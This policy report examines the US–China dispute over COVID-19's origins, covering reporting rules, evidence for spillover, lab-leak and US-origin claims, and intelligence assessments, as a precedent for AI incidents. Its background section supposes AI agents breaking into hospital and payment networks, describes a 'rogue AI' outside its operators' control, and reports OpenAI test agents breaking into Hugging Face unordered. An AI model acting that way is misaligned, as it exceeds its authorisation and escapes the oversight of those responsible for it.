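# The US–China dispute over COVID-19's origins and data as a precedent for AI incidents

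## Background: the outbreak, the duty to report it, and AI incidents of unclear origin

The United States and China disagree about where COVID-19 came from and whether China gave other countries the information they needed to fight the virus and trace its origin. The dispute began in the first months of 2020 and has outlasted the pandemic. It has some bearing on AI policy because the same two countries lead the world in building advanced AI systems, and because their governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for reporting AI incidents to each other. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, through misuse, malfunction or action its operators did not intend. If an incident affected both countries and nobody could tell at first who or what had caused it, Washington and Beijing would have to decide whether to help each other before they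 knew whom to blame, roughly as they did in 2020.

### The outbreak and the two governments

In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan, a city in central China, noticed clusters of unusual pneumonia, many of them among people with ties to the Huanan seafood market. Chinese experts confirmed on 20 January 2020 that the disease passed between people, and the authorities locked the city down three days later. The World Health Organization (WHO) first described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March. By then 114 countries had reported 118,000 cases, according to *COVID-19* (2021) by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a review body that WHO convened. The disease has killed more than seven million people, according to Down To Earth's *COVID-19, seven years on* (2026). An American senator linked the virus to a Wuhan laboratory on 30 January 2020, and in mid-March a Chinese foreign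 ministry spokesperson suggested that the US Army had brought it to Wuhan, according to a 2020 history of the accusations by Think Global Health, a website of the Council on Foreign Relations. As of December 2026 there is no agreed origin. WHO's expert panel on the question judged in June 2025 that the available evidence pointed towards an animal source, but the organisation's head said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table" (WHO, 2025). The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin.

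Relations between the two governments were poor in January 2020, but briefly improving. The United States had officially treated China as a strategic rival since 2017. The two had been raising tariffs on each other's goods since 2018, and in 2019 the United States restricted sales to Huawei, China's largest telecoms manufacturer. On 15 January 2020, eight days before the Wuhan lockdown, they signed a partial trade deal that left most of the tariffs in place. China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. President Trump had a reason to keep the deal alive, and on 24 January he publicly thanked President Xi for China's efforts and transparency. The dispute over COVID-19 therefore began between rivals who had just signed an agreement and had some interest in protecting it. This matters when using the episode as a precedent, because relations may be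 different when an AI incident occurs.

### What a state must report, and how fast

The International Health Regulations (IHR) legally require states to notify WHO of events that may become international health emergencies. Under the version in force in 2020, WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005), local health workers who see disease or deaths above the expected level must report at once to the level above them, and officials there must pass anything urgent to the national government. The national government must assess the report within 48 hours. If it judges that the event may be an international emergency, it has another 24 hours to tell WHO.

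The assessment turns on a test with four conditions, which the Independent Panel summarises: a serious impact on public health, an unusual or unexpected event, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. Any two are enough. A few diseases, smallpox and SARS among them, count automatically. (SARS is the illness that a related coronavirus caused in 2002–2004.)

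The rules give a government 48 hours to assess a report that reaches the capital and another 24 hours to notify the WHO, so it can comply and still take three days. Neither limit covers the time a report spends in a hospital or a city health office, although the rules call for immediate reporting there too. The 48 hours appear in an annex, as a capacity that every state must build, and the 24 hours begin only when the assessment ends. Since the government decides when it has finished assessing, outsiders will find it hard to prove that it was late.

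After notifying WHO of an event, a state must keep sending it timely and accurate information, including laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths and, where possible, the source of the risk. Article 7 of WHO's Regulations, which bears directly on the later dispute, requires a state with evidence of an unexpected or unusual event to share all relevant public health information "irrespective of origin or source". A government therefore has the same duty whether it suspects an infected animal or an accident in its own laboratory, and it may not wait until it knows which was the cause.

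### What WHO cannot do

WHO cannot enter a country without permission or make a government hand over data. It may pick up reports from the press or other sources, which is how it first heard of the Wuhan cases, and ask the state concerned to verify them. The state must then give a first reply within 24 hours. Under Article 10 of the Regulations, WHO "shall offer to collaborate" in assessing the danger. If the state declines, WHO may share what it has with other countries and encourage the state to accept the offer. When a state does report information, WHO generally may not pass it to other governments until certain conditions hold, such as a declared emergency or confirmed international spread. The Regulations contain no penalty for a breach. A dispute between two states goes to binding arbitration only if both have agreed to it.

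In June 2021 a reporter asked Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, how the organisation would compel China to be more open. Ryan replied that WHO "doesn't have the power to compel anyone in this regard" (Reuters, *WHO official says can't force China to give more information on COVID-19*, 2021).

The Independent Panel had proposed changing this a month earlier. It wanted WHO to have the authority to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's prior approval, and to send investigators to the relevant sites at short notice, with visas arranged in advance. Governments agreed to much less. They amended the Regulations in 2024, in a process that the United States had started, according to Burci's *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (2026). The amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision*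 (2024), keeps the 24-hour limit, and WHO still only offers its help. The main change on this point is that if a state refuses the offer and the risk is grave enough, WHO "should" now inform other states, where the earlier text said it "may". The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. They do not bind the United States, which formally rejected them, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries.

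### What sequences and patient records are for

Two kinds of data recur in the dispute. One is the viral genome sequence. A genome is the complete set of genetic instructions of an organism or a virus. A coronavirus genome is a single strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and its sequence is the order of the strand's roughly 30,000 chemical letters. Laboratories read the sequence from a patient's sample and record it as a text file, so a country can share it with the world in minutes without shipping any virus.

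The sequence helps stop an outbreak by making a test possible. The standard test, PCR, detects stretches of genetic material that belong to one virus and not to its relatives, and scientists need the sequence to choose those stretches. Chinese scientists had the materials for such a test by 10 January 2020, a day before the first full sequence became public and laboratories elsewhere could start on their own tests. Vaccine makers used the sequence too. The American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of the sequence's publication.

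Tracing an outbreak takes many viral genome sequences, preferably early ones. A virus picks up occasional copying errors as it spreads, and SARS-CoV-2 picked up about two a month along any one chain of infection. Scientists can compare the errors in samples from different patients to draw a family tree of the infections and estimate when the common ancestor of all the samples was circulating. Samples from the first weeks are closest to the root of the tree, so even thousands of sequences from the following summer cannot replace them.

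Patient records are the other kind. They show when each person fell ill, where they lived and worked, and whom they had met. Early in an outbreak, doctors can use them to see whether the disease is passing between people, for example when a nurse or a relative who never went near the market falls ill. Later, they help investigators find where the first infections cluster. Investigators can easily read too much into these records. The Independent Panel cited work that tied only 55–66% of confirmed early cases to the Huanan market, and took this as a sign that the market may have amplified the outbreak rather than started it. The share also depends on where doctors looked, and it will be too high if a visit to the market was one of their reasons for testing a patient.

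Sharing early outbreak data is awkward for a government because the same records serve both public health and investigation. A list of the first hundred patients helps an epidemiologist in Seoul or Atlanta, but it is also evidence about where the outbreak began and who knew of it when. A foreign government that asks for the list to protect its own population is asking for that evidence too, even if it doesn't intend to. The two purposes can conflict. Local authorities closed and cleaned the Huanan market between 31 December and 1 January, which was a sensible precaution against infection but also removed traces a later investigator would have wanted.

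By 2025 the early data had long since stopped being useful for fighting the disease, but it could still help trace the virus's origin. WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. China had shared none of this with WHO or its expert panel.

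### AI incidents of unclear origin

Suppose AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, begin to break into hospital and payment networks in several countries at once. The traffic seems to come from data centres in one of the two rival states, whose government says it did not order the break-ins and does not yet understand them. There are four broad possibilities.

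- A state's attack: a government or its armed forces directed the system at a target.
- A criminal's misuse: someone outside government stole, bought or downloaded a capable system and turned it to fraud, extortion or sabotage.
- An accident at a developer: a company made a mistake, such as a faulty update or a test without proper confinement, and the effects escaped its premises.
- A system acting on its own: the AI is operating outside the direction of the people responsible for it, who cannot readily stop it. The usual name for this is loss of control, and for the system itself, a rogue AI.

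In practice, an incident can fit more than one category. A criminal might steal a system and then lose control of it, or a government might ignore criminals operating from its territory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was both a developer's accident and an act that no person had ordered.

A rival deciding whether to help has good reason to want to know whether it faces a rogue AI, an attack, criminal misuse or an accident. If an AI has gone rogue, both governments gain from containing it quickly, and each would want the other's technical records and knowledge of which networks the AI has entered. If it is an attack, sharing that information shows the attacker which intrusions the victim has found and which it has missed. Criminal misuse calls for police work and raises the question of whether the other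 state is sheltering the culprits. After an accident, the victim will want compensation and perhaps an inspection, and the developer will want to protect its trade secrets.

Even a small suspicion that an incident is an attack can stop a rival state from helping. Let *p* be the probability the rival assigns to an attack, *B* its benefit from helping if the incident is not an attack, and *C* its loss from helping if it is. Helping is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pC*, which means *p* must be smaller than *B*/(*B* + *C*). If *C* is nine times *B*, any suspicion above one in ten is enough to stop the help. This calculation is crude. An incident spreading through the rival's own networks raises *B*, perhaps by a lot, and refusing to help has drawbacks of its own. Still, it explains why a denial from the state where the incident began may achieve little. A government that had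 launched an attack would also say it had lost control of a system, so the statement alone gives the rival hardly any reason to lower *p*.

### The inference from COVID-19 to AI

A shared threat is a danger that harms two rival states and that both would be better off fighting together. The case for expecting the worst of an AI incident starts from the claim that the pandemic was one:

1. COVID-19 was a shared threat to the United States and China.
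2. The two governments nevertheless failed to cooperate against it.
3. They failed partly because the origin of the virus was unclear, which left each free to accuse the other.
4. An AI incident of unclear origin would be similar in the ways that count.
5. So after such an incident, the two governments should be expected to trade blame when they ought to be exchanging information.

The virus threatened both countries, and they largely failed to cooperate against it, although Chinese scientists did publish a genome in January 2020. It is much harder to show that uncertainty about the virus's origin caused the dispute. The two governments were already fighting over tariffs and Huawei, and the United States had a presidential election that November, so they might have fallen out even if everybody had known the source. Late reporting would have angered Americans even if someone had found the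 infected animal in the first week. If the dispute would have happened anyway, better methods of attribution (judging who or what caused an event, and whether it was deliberate) would do little to prevent a quarrel over an AI incident. But if the uncertainty did drive the accusations, fast and credible attribution would be among the most useful things the two governments could prepare.

The pandemic may also be an imperfect precedent for AI incidents. A doctor can treat a COVID-19 patient, and a city can close its schools, without knowing where the virus came from. The right response to an AI incident may depend on its cause from the first hour, so an unclear origin could do more damage than it did in 2020. Other differences may reduce the damage, since computers, unlike infected animals, often keep records of what they have done. The dispute is also a single case, between two particular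 governments in an election year.

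## Three accounts of where the virus came from

There are three competing accounts of the virus's origin. None has direct proof, and the evidence for them is very unequal. Many virologists think that the virus passed from an infected animal to people at the Huanan market, which is called a spillover, or a natural or zoonotic origin. The American government now holds that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which is popularly called a lab leak. A lab leak is one kind of research-related incident, a term that also covers a scientist catching a virus while collecting samples in the field. The Chinese government rejects the laboratory account and argues that the virus may have been spreading in the United States before the outbreak in Wuhan. Nearly all the peer-reviewed data concern spillover. Much of the evidence for a laboratory accident is circumstantial or held in intelligence files,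 and there is very little evidence for a US origin.

### Where the first patients lived

In *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter* (2022), Worobey, Levy and colleagues used published maps to work out where 155 patients who fell ill in December 2019 had lived, and compared these locations with the homes of Wuhan residents of similar ages. The patients lived a median of 4.3 km from the market, compared with about 16 km for the population at large. The 120 patients with no known link to the market lived nearer to it (a median of 4.0 km) than the 35 who had one (5.7 km). Worobey and colleagues' explanation is that stallholders caught the virus at work and lived further away, while the others caught it in or around the market. By January and February, cases no longer clustered near the market and were spread across the city's crowded districts.

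The Independent Panel thought that the market might only have amplified the outbreak. Worobey and colleagues challenged this by counting social-media check-ins. They found that at least 70 markets in Wuhan had more visitors than Huanan, which had 0.12% of the check-ins in that group. Huanan was also one of only four markets in the city that regularly sold live wild mammals. If people had carried the virus to a busy place at random, Huanan would have been an unlikely location. But the check-ins date from 2013 and 2014, and factors other than visitor numbers also help a virus spread. A large outbreak in June 2020 centred on Xinfadi, Beijing's main wholesale food market, and investigators did not attribute it to a wild animal.

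*Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* (2023) raises the more serious objection that the bias that can inflate the share of patients with a market link can also distort a map. Chinese officials suspected the market from the start and searched in and around it, so the patients they found would centre on it wherever the virus had come from. A later review linked 55 of 168 early patients (33%) to the market, well below the 55–66% that the Independent Panel cited.

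Worobey and colleagues reply that every patient on their map had gone to hospital, so nobody had found them by going door to door near the market. Doctors at several hospitals had also diagnosed the first patients before anyone noticed their shared link to the market. The short median distance from the patients' homes to the market stayed statistically significant until the researchers had removed the 98 patients living closest to it, 63% of the total. A second test measured how far the geographical centre of the cases lay from the market, and its result stayed significant with no more than 38 patients removed.

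Deleting cases corrects for patients whom officials found too easily, but not for patients in other districts whom nobody looked for. *A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses* (2023) judges the list of early cases almost certainly incomplete, since many infections cause no symptoms or resemble other illnesses. The clustering is hard to explain away entirely, but it is probably weaker evidence than the significance tests suggest.

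### What the market swabs can show

From 1 January 2020, the day the market closed, staff of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (Chinese CDC) swabbed its floors, carts, cages and drains. They found the virus in 73 of 923 environmental samples and in none of 457 samples from animals. The animal results are not strong evidence against spillover, because the mammals they tested were mostly rabbits, hedgehogs, strays and similar animals. Nobody has reported testing any of the market's raccoon dogs, fox-like animals that can catch the virus and pass it on. Traders were selling live raccoon dogs there until at least November 2019.

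*Genetic tracing of market wildlife and viruses at the epicenter* (Crits-Christoph, Levy et al., 2024) examined the genetic material in the swabs. On 12 January the Chinese CDC had taken ten samples from each of seven wildlife stalls. Six of the 70 samples contained fragments of the virus, and five came from a single stall. All five contained raccoon dog DNA. They also contained human DNA, but it was not the most abundant mammalian DNA in any of them. The drain in front of the stall also tested positive for the virus.

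This evidence places the virus and a plausible animal host in the same small space. It doesn't show that the animal was infected, because a sick stallholder could have left the same traces. Crits-Christoph and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a stallholder would most likely have caught the virus from the animals on sale.

*Association between SARS-CoV-2 and metagenomic content of samples* (Bloom, 2023) measured the amount of virus in each market sample and compared it with the amount of DNA from each species. In 14 samples, at least a fifth of the DNA from vertebrates and their near relatives came from raccoon dogs. Thirteen of these samples contained no trace of the virus, and the other contained one viral fragment among about 200 million fragments. Across the market, the amount of virus correlated most strongly with the amount of DNA from largemouth bass and catfish, which cannot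 catch the virus.

Bloom and Crits-Christoph and colleagues used different thresholds, which is why their figures seem to contradict each other. Bloom's count of 14 leaves out samples with smaller amounts of raccoon dog DNA, some of which contained the virus. The correlation with fish probably reflects where infected people had been standing, so it tells us little about whether raccoon dogs were infected. Bloom concluded that the swabs could not show whether any animal was infected. In a reply to Bloom, *What we can and cannot learn from SARS-CoV-2 and animals*, Débarre (2023) agrees that the swabs cannot identify an animal host, because the virus had already spread widely among people in the market before the swabbing began. The evidence is firmer that susceptible live animals were on sale in the corner of the market with the most positive samples.

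### One introduction or two

The early viral genomes fall into two branches, lineages A and B, which differ at only two letters. Lineage A is closer to bat viruses and so looks older, but lineage B was detected first and was more common, and all eleven genomes from people with direct links to the market belong to it. *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2* (Pekar, Magee and colleagues, 2022) proposed that both lineages already existed in animals and jumped to humans separately, lineage B around 18 November 2019 and lineage A within weeks. If so, a laboratory accident is much less likely, since it would have to happen twice in a short time with slightly different viruses.

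Pekar and colleagues supported the idea with a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another:

Bayes factor = P(data | two introductions) ÷ P(data | one introduction)

They first published a value of about 60. After other researchers found errors in the calculation, they corrected it to about 4.3.

The corrected value, 4.3, comes from 1,100 simulated epidemics, each starting from one infection. In 47.5% of them, at least 100 branches started at the root of the family tree, as happened at the base of both real lineages. The probability that two independent introductions would both show this is 0.475², or 22.6%. Of the 1,100 simulations, 34, or 3.1%, reproduced the whole observed tree from a single introduction. Dividing 22.6 by 3.1 gives 7.3, and adjusting for which sequence was probably the ancestor lowers that to 4.3.

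*Purported quantitative support for multiple introductions of SARS-CoV-2 into humans* (McCowan, 2025) shows that this comparison held a single introduction to a stricter standard than two introductions. To count as a match, a single introduction also had to produce two lineages, each making up at least 30% of the total, with roots at least two letters apart. Pekar and colleagues did not impose these conditions on pairs of introductions. *Bayesian Re-Analysis of the Phylogenetic Topology of Early SARS-CoV-2 Case Sequences* (Weissman, 2025) compares this to a burglary investigation in which a witness saw a blue Toyota. The police ask whether one suspect drives a blue Toyota, but only whether the other drives a car.

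Weissman paired the simulations that Pekar and colleagues had run and found that only about 18% of the pairs were close enough in size, even if both introductions happened on the same day. That alone cuts the Bayes factor for two introductions from 7.3 to about 1.3. McCowan ran 110,000 simulated pairs under the full conditions and got a Bayes factor of 0.5 or 0.3, depending on how the viruses had diverged in animals beforehand. This result is weak evidence for a single introduction, which predicts the data two or three times better than two introductions do.

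Supporters of two introductions make a separate argument based on the molecular clock, the steady rate at which a virus picks up mutations. Lineage B has more mutations than expected if it descended from lineage A in humans. *Recently reported SARS-CoV-2 genomes suggested to be intermediate* (2025), from researchers who had proposed the two introductions, finds the same mismatch with newer data. It also concludes that two genomes that appeared intermediate between the lineages were later descendants.

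The spillover account could still be true without any of this, since one infected animal is enough to start an epidemic. But its supporters would lose the argument that supporters of the laboratory account found hardest to answer.

### The case for a research-related incident

People who favour a laboratory accident usually begin with geography. The closest known relatives of the virus live in bats in southern China and Laos, far from Wuhan. The Wuhan Institute of Virology (WIV), China's leading centre for research on such viruses, had spent more than a decade collecting samples from bats in the south and bringing them to Wuhan. To many people, an outbreak of a new coronavirus similar to those found in bats looks like too much of a coincidence in the same city. Critics usually reply that traders also move live animals over long distances. Crits-Christoph and colleagues point out that SARS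 also first appeared more than 1,000 km from its nearest relatives in bats.

Shi Zhengli, who led the institute's coronavirus research, told the journal *Science* in 2020 that the group had worked at biosafety levels 2 and 3. Level 2 is an ordinary laboratory with modest precautions, and many virologists abroad thought it too low for viruses related to SARS. Laboratory staff in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught SARS in accidents at work in 2003 and 2004, after the original epidemic had ended.

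In 2018 the EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organisation, asked DARPA, the US military's research agency, for about $14 million to fund DEFUSE, a project on bat coronaviruses with the WIV among its partners. Among other things, they planned to study what happens when viruses of this family acquire a furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the spike protein that helps a virus enter human cells. SARS-CoV-2 has such a site, and none of its known close relatives does. DARPA turned the proposal down, and it became public in 2021. Supporters of the laboratory account cite it as evidence that people connected with Wuhan had thought of making a virus with this feature.

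DEFUSE is evidence that researchers had the idea, but nobody has shown that anyone carried it out in Wuhan. Most of the genetic work was to take place in North Carolina, although supporters of the laboratory account reply that laboratories often begin work before they have funding for it, or pay for it some other way. Furin cleavage sites have also evolved naturally in more distant coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS, a severe respiratory disease that people catch from camels. A harder problem for the laboratory account is that it requires a parent virus that the WIV never disclosed. The closest virus the institute has reported holding is about 96% identical to SARS-CoV-2, which leaves more than a thousand differences, far too many for it to be the parent. The WIV could have held a closer one, since it took its database of samples and sequences offline in September 2019 (it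 blamed hacking attempts) and has not let outsiders check it. But its secrecy is weak evidence, because it would look much the same if the institute had no such virus.

The failure to find an infected animal is probably the argument against spillover that has strengthened most with time. After the SARS outbreak, scientists found closely related viruses in civets and raccoon dogs within months. Nearly seven years after the first cases in Wuhan, they have found nothing comparable. Worobey and colleagues answer that markets and farms stayed open for over a year after the first SARS cases, whereas in early 2020 farmers in western Hubei quickly sold, released or killed nearly a million animals, apparently without testing them. Because the search missed the most likely animals, its failure is only weak evidence against spillover. Still, spillover is the account that predicts an infected animal,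 so each further year without finding one should lower confidence in it a little.

The laboratory account also has to explain why the known early cases surrounded a market on the other side of the Yangtze from the WIV. None of the first 174 known patients was a scientist working on bat coronaviruses, according to *A Critical Analysis*. Perhaps a laboratory worker had a mild infection and started a chain of transmission that nobody noticed until it reached the market. Some people suspect a different laboratory, at the Wuhan Center for Disease Control, which moved to a site a few hundred metres from the market in early December 2019. Nobody has published evidence that this laboratory held the virus either.

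The peer-reviewed case for a research-related incident consists mainly of arguments about the genome and the missing records, and of criticism of the market studies. No published study contains direct evidence of an accident.

### What the intelligence agencies concluded

Intelligence agencies may know more than scientists have published, but they have released their conclusions with very little of the evidence behind them. American agencies attach a confidence level to a judgment, which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability that the conclusion is true. An agency with low confidence may lean clearly one way, but its information is thin, fragmentary or of doubtful reliability.

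| When | Who | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four US agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Infected animal | Low |
| August 2021 | FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| February 2023 | US Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
| January 2025 | CIA | Research-related | Low |
| 2020, reported in March 2025 | BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service | Laboratory | Gave a probability of 80–95% |

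The American judgments for 2021 come from a declassified summary by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies. The summary did not name the FBI, but the bureau's director confirmed its view in 2023. The Department of Energy and the CIA were both undecided in 2021. The CIA added that a natural origin remained plausible, and American officials said the agency had re-examined old material and had no new intelligence. By January 2025, three American agencies favoured a laboratory origin and four favoured an animal origin, nearly all with low confidence.

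The German figure is a probability, so it can't be compared directly with an American confidence level, although it looks much firmer. According to the newspapers *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, reached it in 2020 using public material and data secretly obtained from Chinese research institutes, and two successive German governments kept it secret. Outsiders can't check the data.

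The most informative American document is probably a report that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sent to Congress in June 2023, which contains points for both sides. The agencies judged that some WIV researchers had probably handled SARS-like viruses without adequate precautions. Several researchers had fallen ill in autumn 2019, but their symptoms fitted other illnesses as well as COVID-19, and the agencies thought the illnesses neither supported nor refuted either account. The agencies had no indication that the institute had held the virus or a close ancestor before the pandemic, and no direct evidence of a specific accident.

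### The White House page

In April 2025, the White House replaced the government's main COVID-19 websites with a page giving five reasons to believe that the virus leaked from a laboratory. The reasons closely follow a December 2024 report by a Republican-led subcommittee of the House of Representatives.

The first of the White House page's five points is that the virus has a biological characteristic "not found in nature". If this means the furin cleavage site, the claim is wrong, although the virus's known close relatives do lack the site. The second is that all cases stem from a single introduction into humans. McCowan and Weissman give that some support, but a factor of two or three is far too small to establish it, and a single introduction is also consistent with spillover. The page also cites the WIV's research and safety standards, the researchers who fell ill in 2019, and the lack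 of evidence for a natural origin, which it says should have surfaced by now. The White House published no new data from Wuhan to support any of the five points.

*The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2*, a paper by five virologists, argued in March 2020 that no laboratory scenario was plausible. The White House page opens with a complaint about the paper, alleging that Anthony Fauci, then head of the main US institute for infectious-disease research, prompted it to promote a natural origin. Private messages that the House subcommittee obtained show that some of the virologists took a laboratory origin seriously just weeks before they published. They told Congress that the evidence had changed their minds. Four of the five, Andersen, Garry, Holmes and Rambaut, also co-wrote all three of the main papers supporting spillover (Worobey et al., Pekar et al. and Crits-Christoph et al.). Those papers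 should therefore not count as three independent confirmations, though the overlap is no reason to think their data wrong.

*Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the release of Fauci's pandemic diaries in July 2026 revived the argument over his conduct. An American official's diary can show how the US government handled the question of the virus's origin, but it would be evidence about the origin itself only if it recorded unpublished facts from Wuhan.

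### Accident or weapon

People often confuse two questions about a laboratory origin. The first is whether scientists had collected the virus from a bat and stored it, grown it in cells or animals, or altered its genes. The second is whether it reached the public by accident or because someone released it deliberately. Both altered and natural viruses can escape by accident. DEFUSE is relevant only to the claim that scientists altered the virus, whereas poor safety would make an accident with any virus more likely. A virus counts as a weapon only if someone developed it to do harm.

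The American agencies disagreed about the virus's origin, but in 2021 and again in 2023 they all judged that nobody had developed it as a biological weapon, including the FBI and the Department of Energy, which favoured a laboratory origin. In 2021 they also judged that Chinese officials had not known of the virus before the outbreak began. Most agencies thought that scientists had probably not engineered it, though in 2021 they had low confidence in this judgement. A deliberate release would also make little sense, because the virus would strike China's own population first.

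The distinction between an accident and a weapon can still blur in practice. The 2023 report noted that WIV staff had worked with Chinese army scientists on public health and biosafety, and DARPA, which received the DEFUSE proposal, is part of the Pentagon. Each government can therefore point to a military connection on the other side, although defensive research of this kind is common. The distinction matters because a weapon would make a state an aggressor, rather than negligent and perhaps liable for the damage.

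### The US-origin claim

Chinese officials have put forward several versions of this claim, which don't fit together very well. In one, American soldiers brought the virus to the Military World Games, which Wuhan hosted from 18 to 27 October 2019. In another, it escaped from Fort Detrick, a US Army base in Maryland with a laboratory for dangerous germs. Chinese officials and scientists have also suggested that it arrived on imported frozen food, not necessarily from the United States.

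All three accounts start from something real. American service members did compete in games in Wuhan in October 2019, and a Pentagon report that became public in 2025 lists seven who had symptoms resembling COVID-19 during or after the games. Nobody tested them for the virus, which was then unknown, and colds are common at that time of year. Even if they had COVID-19, they could as easily have caught it in Wuhan as brought it there. Pekar and colleagues put the first human infection with lineage B between 23 October and 8 December, a window that barely overlaps with the games. Tests on more than 40,000 samples from blood donors in Wuhan up to December 2019 found no sign of the virus.

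The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted research on the most dangerous germs at Fort Detrick in the summer of 2019, partly because the laboratory was not decontaminating its waste water properly. Nobody has linked the lapse to a coronavirus or found an early cluster of COVID-19 around the base. In October 2020, Chinese scientists reported live virus on the packaging of imported frozen cod in the port of Qingdao, but by then the virus had already spread around the world. Frozen food could have started the pandemic only if people or animals in the exporting country were infected in 2019, and there is no trace of an outbreak there.

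The Chinese government set out its official position on 28 April 2025, ten days after the White House page appeared, in the white paper *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing: China's Actions and Stance*. It argues that China shared information promptly and has done its part in the search for the origin, and that a laboratory leak is extremely unlikely, as the WHO-convened joint study found in 2021. It also says that substantial evidence suggests the virus may have emerged in the United States earlier than the American government admits and before the outbreak in China, and that the next stage of the search should therefore take place there.

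The best evidence that the virus was in the United States early comes from US government researchers, and Chinese officials have often cited it. The researchers tested 7,389 blood donations that Americans had given between 13 December 2019 and 17 January 2020, and found antibodies that reacted to the virus in 106 of them, or 1.4%. A test that wrongly flagged one uninfected person in seventy would produce about the same result, and antibodies against common colds can cause such errors. The researchers thought that some of the infections were probably real. But a person with antibodies in mid-December would most likely have caught the virus in late November or early December, when it was probably already spreading in Wuhan.

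The genetic evidence is strongly against an American origin. Some researchers had proposed that genomes like that of the first known American patient were the ancestor of all the others, but Pekar and colleagues gave this a probability below 0.1% in each of their analyses. Even if the proposal were true, it would not suggest an American origin, because the patient had travelled from Wuhan to Washington State in January 2020.

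Some peer-reviewed work does challenge the focus on Wuhan. *Was Wuhan the early epicenter of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, by Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), most of them at Chinese institutions, critiques the idea that the city was the early epicentre. But doubts about Wuhan don't establish where else the virus began, so the claim that it came from the United States would need its own evidence. That claim is far weaker than either of the other two.

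### What would settle it

The decisive evidence for spillover would be a closely related virus in an animal, together with signs that the animal, or others in the same trade, had it before people did. Scientists have a fair idea of how close the match should be. The viruses they found in civets after SARS and in camels for MERS were more than 99.8% identical to the human ones, according to *Evolutionary trajectory of diverse SARS-CoV-2 variants at the beginning of COVID-19 outbreak* (2024). In a genome of 30,000 letters, that means fewer than about 60 differences, while the nearest known bat virus has more than 900. Frozen samples from the Huanan market's raccoon dogs would be ideal, if anyone kept them. Antibodies in older breeding animals on the farms that supplied the market could also have helped, but few of those animals can still be alive.

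Proving a laboratory origin would require a record or stored sample showing that a laboratory in Wuhan had the virus, or something nearly identical, before December 2019. A blood sample taken from a laboratory worker in autumn 2019 and containing antibodies specific to the virus would be nearly as strong evidence. Complete freezer inventories and sequencing records from the Wuhan Institute of Virology could also be strong evidence against a laboratory origin, provided outsiders could be sure that nobody had edited them.

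To establish the US-origin claim, its supporters would need a viral genome from an American sample reliably dated to before November 2019. That genome would also have to be closer to the root of the virus's family tree than the genomes from Wuhan. Antibodies alone are not enough, because antibody tests can give false positives.

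## Three views of what the dispute predicts for an AI incident

People who write about AI and US–China relations draw three different lessons from how the two governments behaved while the origin of COVID-19 was in question. They rarely try to settle where the virus came from. The pessimistic view is that rivals will conceal and accuse again when the origin of an AI incident is unclear. The preparedness view is that the failure of 2020 was avoidable, and that contacts and procedures agreed beforehand can prevent a repeat. The disanalogy view is that AI incidents differ too much from outbreaks for COVID-19 to predict much in either direction. Most writers give the pandemic only a sentence or two, so readers have to infer many of the steps in their arguments.

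### The pessimistic reading

With the steps filled in, the argument is:

1. In the first weeks of the outbreak, Chinese authorities held back information that other countries needed, even though the virus threatened China too.
2. Their reasons were lasting ones: officials who report bad news risk their careers, and the Communist Party guards its reputation.
3. An AI accident would give them the same reasons to keep quiet, plus commercial and military secrets to protect.
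4. So China would probably conceal a serious AI accident, whatever it had promised.
5. Concealment leaves the cause in doubt, and a rival that can't rule out an attack will tend to suspect one.
6. So the two governments would trade accusations again and withhold information that both needed.

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the case for the first four premises in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, an essay in Foreign Affairs (2023). They treat COVID-19 as one of a series of cover-ups. In the 1990s, local officials suppressed reports of contaminated blood while at least a million people caught HIV, and many of those officials were later promoted. The government covered up SARS for about four months. It then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up but, in their view,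 behaved much the same way over COVID-19. They add that censorship stops the public from learning about disasters, so companies and officials feel little pressure to become more careful. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said the authorities had harassed, detained and discredited people who raised the alarm about each of the three diseases, which probably discourages others from coming forward.

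Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, argue in *Cooperate or Compete* (Force Distance Times, 2024) that the pandemic is a reason not to work with China on AI safety. They think the virus probably came from a Chinese laboratory, but their argument doesn't depend on it. "Regardless of COVID's origin", they write, Beijing refused to share critical information when it mattered most. They also cite China's breaches of North Korea sanctions it had voted for, its climate pledges, and the theft of designs from Westinghouse, an American nuclear company then working with China. They expect Beijing to offer cooperation on AI safety in return for American technology, sign agreements and then break them.

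The two essays explain China's silence differently. Drexel and Kelley mostly describe officials who hide bad news from their superiors. If officials hid an AI accident this way, Beijing might not know about it and so could not usefully answer a call from Washington. De la Bruyère and Picarsic describe a government that deliberately deceives foreigners and could use such a call to mislead Washington. Better reporting inside China would help if officials were hiding accidents from Beijing, but it would do little to stop Beijing from lying.

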